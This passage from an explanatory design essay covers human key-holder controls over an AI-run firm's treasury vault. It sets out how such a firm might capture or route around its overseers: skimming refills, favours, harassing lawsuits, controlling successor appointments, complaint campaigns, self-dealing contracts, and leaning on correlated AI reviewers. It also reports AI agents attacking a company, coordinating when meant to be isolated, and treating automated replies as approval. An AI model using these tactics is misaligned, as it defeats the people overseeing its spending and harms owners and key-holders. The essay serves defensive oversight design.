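Refills would remain the easiest way to take money slowly. If a tenth of each refill went on invented expenses, the loss would be $50,000 each time and $1.2 million over 24 refills. Each request would look normal, so the key-holders would need an auditor to compare the firm's spending with what it had actually received.

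### Favours, lawsuits and replacements

The bribery model in the previous section assumed that someone could prove a sale. The firm could instead offer lawful favours, such as a consulting contract for a key-holder's employer or a later seat on the firm's board. The key-holders therefore agree to take no business from the firm or its suppliers during their terms or for three years afterwards. It would be harder to extend this agreement to their former colleagues and relatives.

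Prepaying the fees removes a simpler form of pressure, the firm's threat to stop paying a strict key-holder. Paying five key-holders $100,000 a year each for five years takes $2.5 million up front, and the firm cannot recover this money or add to it.

The firm could also sue a key-holder personally after every refusal, since an AI system can draft legal claims at little cost. Even a weak claim would take up the key-holder's time, and signing the next request might then seem easier than facing another lawsuit. The trustee therefore pays for the key-holders' lawyers and insurance. Disputes go to an arbitrator, who can order a new hearing of a request but holds no key. These measures would not protect a key-holder from threats or an invented scandal.

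Replacing the key-holders could be easier than winning them over. Their terms last five years, and one ends each year. If the firm chose the successors, it would have a friendly quorum after filling the third vacancy, without bribing or deceiving anyone.

The firm could reach the same result indirectly. If its insurer appointed a key-holder and the firm could change insurers, it could in effect change the key-holder. The design therefore fixes three outside bodies in advance. Professional bodies often name arbitrators under contracts, so the task would be familiar to them. The firm might also buy shares through a company it controlled and outvote the other shareholders, but that would give it only two of the five appointments.

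To replace a key-holder, three of the other four must sign the change, and the vault applies it after 30 days. The departing key-holder has no vote. An AI-run firm could exploit this process by sending an appointing body a steady supply of well-written complaints about whichever key-holder asked the hardest questions. The body must therefore hear the key-holder's answer and ask the other four before it decides.

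### AI reviewers and AI key-holders

The firm could also offer each key-holder a free AI assistant to summarize requests and look for problems. If the assistant ran on the same model as the firm, or took instructions from the firm, the firm would be reviewing its own proposals.

Even an assistant with no hidden instructions may trust a similar system too readily. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI models to help analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The models were similar to those that had carried out the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying the analysis was "very credulous". The agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis.

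AI reviewers can catch what people miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the checker had allowed. In this design, each key-holder picks and pays for an AI assistant from a developer the firm does not use. The assistant can object to a request but cannot sign it.

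Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, though it included only two examples of the newer kind.

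Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the problem. Among ten AI judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

For five judges, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.21), or about 2.7.

Correlation matters even more if AI systems hold the keys. At the same 5% risk, a quorum of five independent AI key-holders would accept a given false request 0.12% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, the rate would be about 2.1% under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial), some 18 times higher. The firm might improve its chances further by testing requests on copies of the same models and sending only those that succeeded.

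AI key-holders might also cooperate on purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents coordinated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. All five key-holders in this design are therefore people. A single AI key-holder would not get tired, but if the firm captured it, the firm would need only two people's signatures to complete the quorum.

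### Money that does not pass through the vault

The firm can lose or give away a lot without asking for a vault payment, or by asking for one that looks fair. The figures below are for the same example.

| What the firm does | Possible loss | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a tenth of its customers to pay a different account | $120,000 a month | The key-holders compare customers' records with the vault's receipts |
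| Proposes a $10 million currency trade at 2% below the market price | $200,000 | The vault enforces a minimum price from an outside source |
| Signs a five-year lease at $400,000 a month | $24 million | Two key-holders countersign large contracts |
| Sells its software cheaply to a company it controls | Most of the software's value | The shareholders must approve such sales |

The lease is the most dangerous of these because it could eventually force the key-holders to open the vault. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that AI agents must have their own money in order to spend on a company's behalf. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) says the power to create or discharge obligations makes an agent a financial actor, while the legal principal remains a person or an institution.

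If the firm stopped paying rent, the landlord could sue and win. The key-holders would then have to approve the payment or risk defying a court. A landlord secretly working with the firm could use this to get money that no honest key-holder would have approved as an ordinary request.

The company can write into its constitution that contracts above $250,000 need two key-holders' signatures. But many legal systems enforce a contract if the other side reasonably believed that whoever signed it had authority, so the company would have to tell its suppliers and lenders about the two-signature rule to benefit from it. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, advise companies to distinguish an agent's access to a system from its actual authority. They also argue that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's legal obligations.

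An agent might also misunderstand its own authority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations the model often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Such a reply could not unlock the vault, which accepts only signatures, but an agent that took it as approval could still make a contract by email.

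Trades are easier to control, although the vault's delay creates a problem. Algithami explains that on a public blockchain, others can see a pending transaction and profit by trading around it. A three-day wait would give them far more time than usual. The price may also fall during the wait if other companies are selling. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports a warning from Germany's central bank that treasury agents built on similar models could show "herd behavior". The key-holders could approve a minimum price and a maximum amount per day, and let the firm choose when to trade within those limits.

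The law and the bank's rules, not the vault's keys, determine who can spend a bank balance. According to The Paypers, Stripe's service lets AI agents settle invoices, move money between accounts and convert currencies, within permissions the business sets. If the firm's AI can log in as the owner, it can probably change those permissions.

On the other hand, a bank may be able to stop or recover a payment, and a court can often order the return of property. Gong also points out that an AI agent cannot simply become a customer in regulated finance, because someone must pass identity checks and open the account. The key-holders could use that requirement by having the bank register two of them as required signatories for large payments.

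### Key-holders who refuse

The rules that make the key-holders hard to capture also make it easy for them to obstruct the firm. Any two of them can cancel any payment except a refill. If each has an independent 5% chance each year of becoming obstructive, the chance that at least two do is 2.3%. Without the right to cancel, it would take three key-holders to block payments, and the chance would be 0.12%.

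The firm can keep operating if two of its five key-holders obstruct it. The other three can replace them one at a time and continue to approve refills of the operating wallet, which need only three signatures. If three refuse to sign, the other two cannot replace anyone or approve refills. The wallet then runs out in about 15 days, but the custodian cannot step in for 180 days. The three could use this gap to demand $1 million each for their signatures.

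A larger operating wallet would give the firm more time, but one holding six months' expenses would let the AI systems spend $6 million without approval, twelve times what they can now. The trustee could instead hold the $6 million and, during a dispute, pay only wages and existing suppliers. This would protect the firm from extortion without giving the AI systems more money to spend without approval, but it would add another party that the firm might try to capture.

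A shorter recovery period would help too, but it would make the custodian more powerful. After 180 days, the custodian alone can move the whole treasury. A firm that had captured the custodian would only need to persuade three key-holders to stop signing, which may be easier than persuading them to sign something false. Honest key-holders can restart the 180 days with a small test payment, but that also takes three signatures.

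Even when everyone behaves well, the arrangement costs $500,000 a year in fees, or 1% of the treasury, not counting lawyers and investigations. The three-day wait can add to this. If a supplier offered a 2% discount on a $2 million bill for payment within two days, the firm would miss out on $40,000. A firm that depended on fast trading or emergency collateral could lose far more, and might not be able to use a vault like this.

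The key-holders could also abuse their position without taking any money. They might approve a new product only if the firm dropped another, or reject suppliers they disliked, and gradually come to run the company. To limit this, their contract could let them refuse requests only for listed reasons, such as a false statement, a hidden conflict of interest or an illegal purpose, and the arbitrator could review each refusal. But then the key-holders would have to approve a truthful request for a reckless purchase. If they could also refuse unwise spending, they would be making some of the firm's business decisions.
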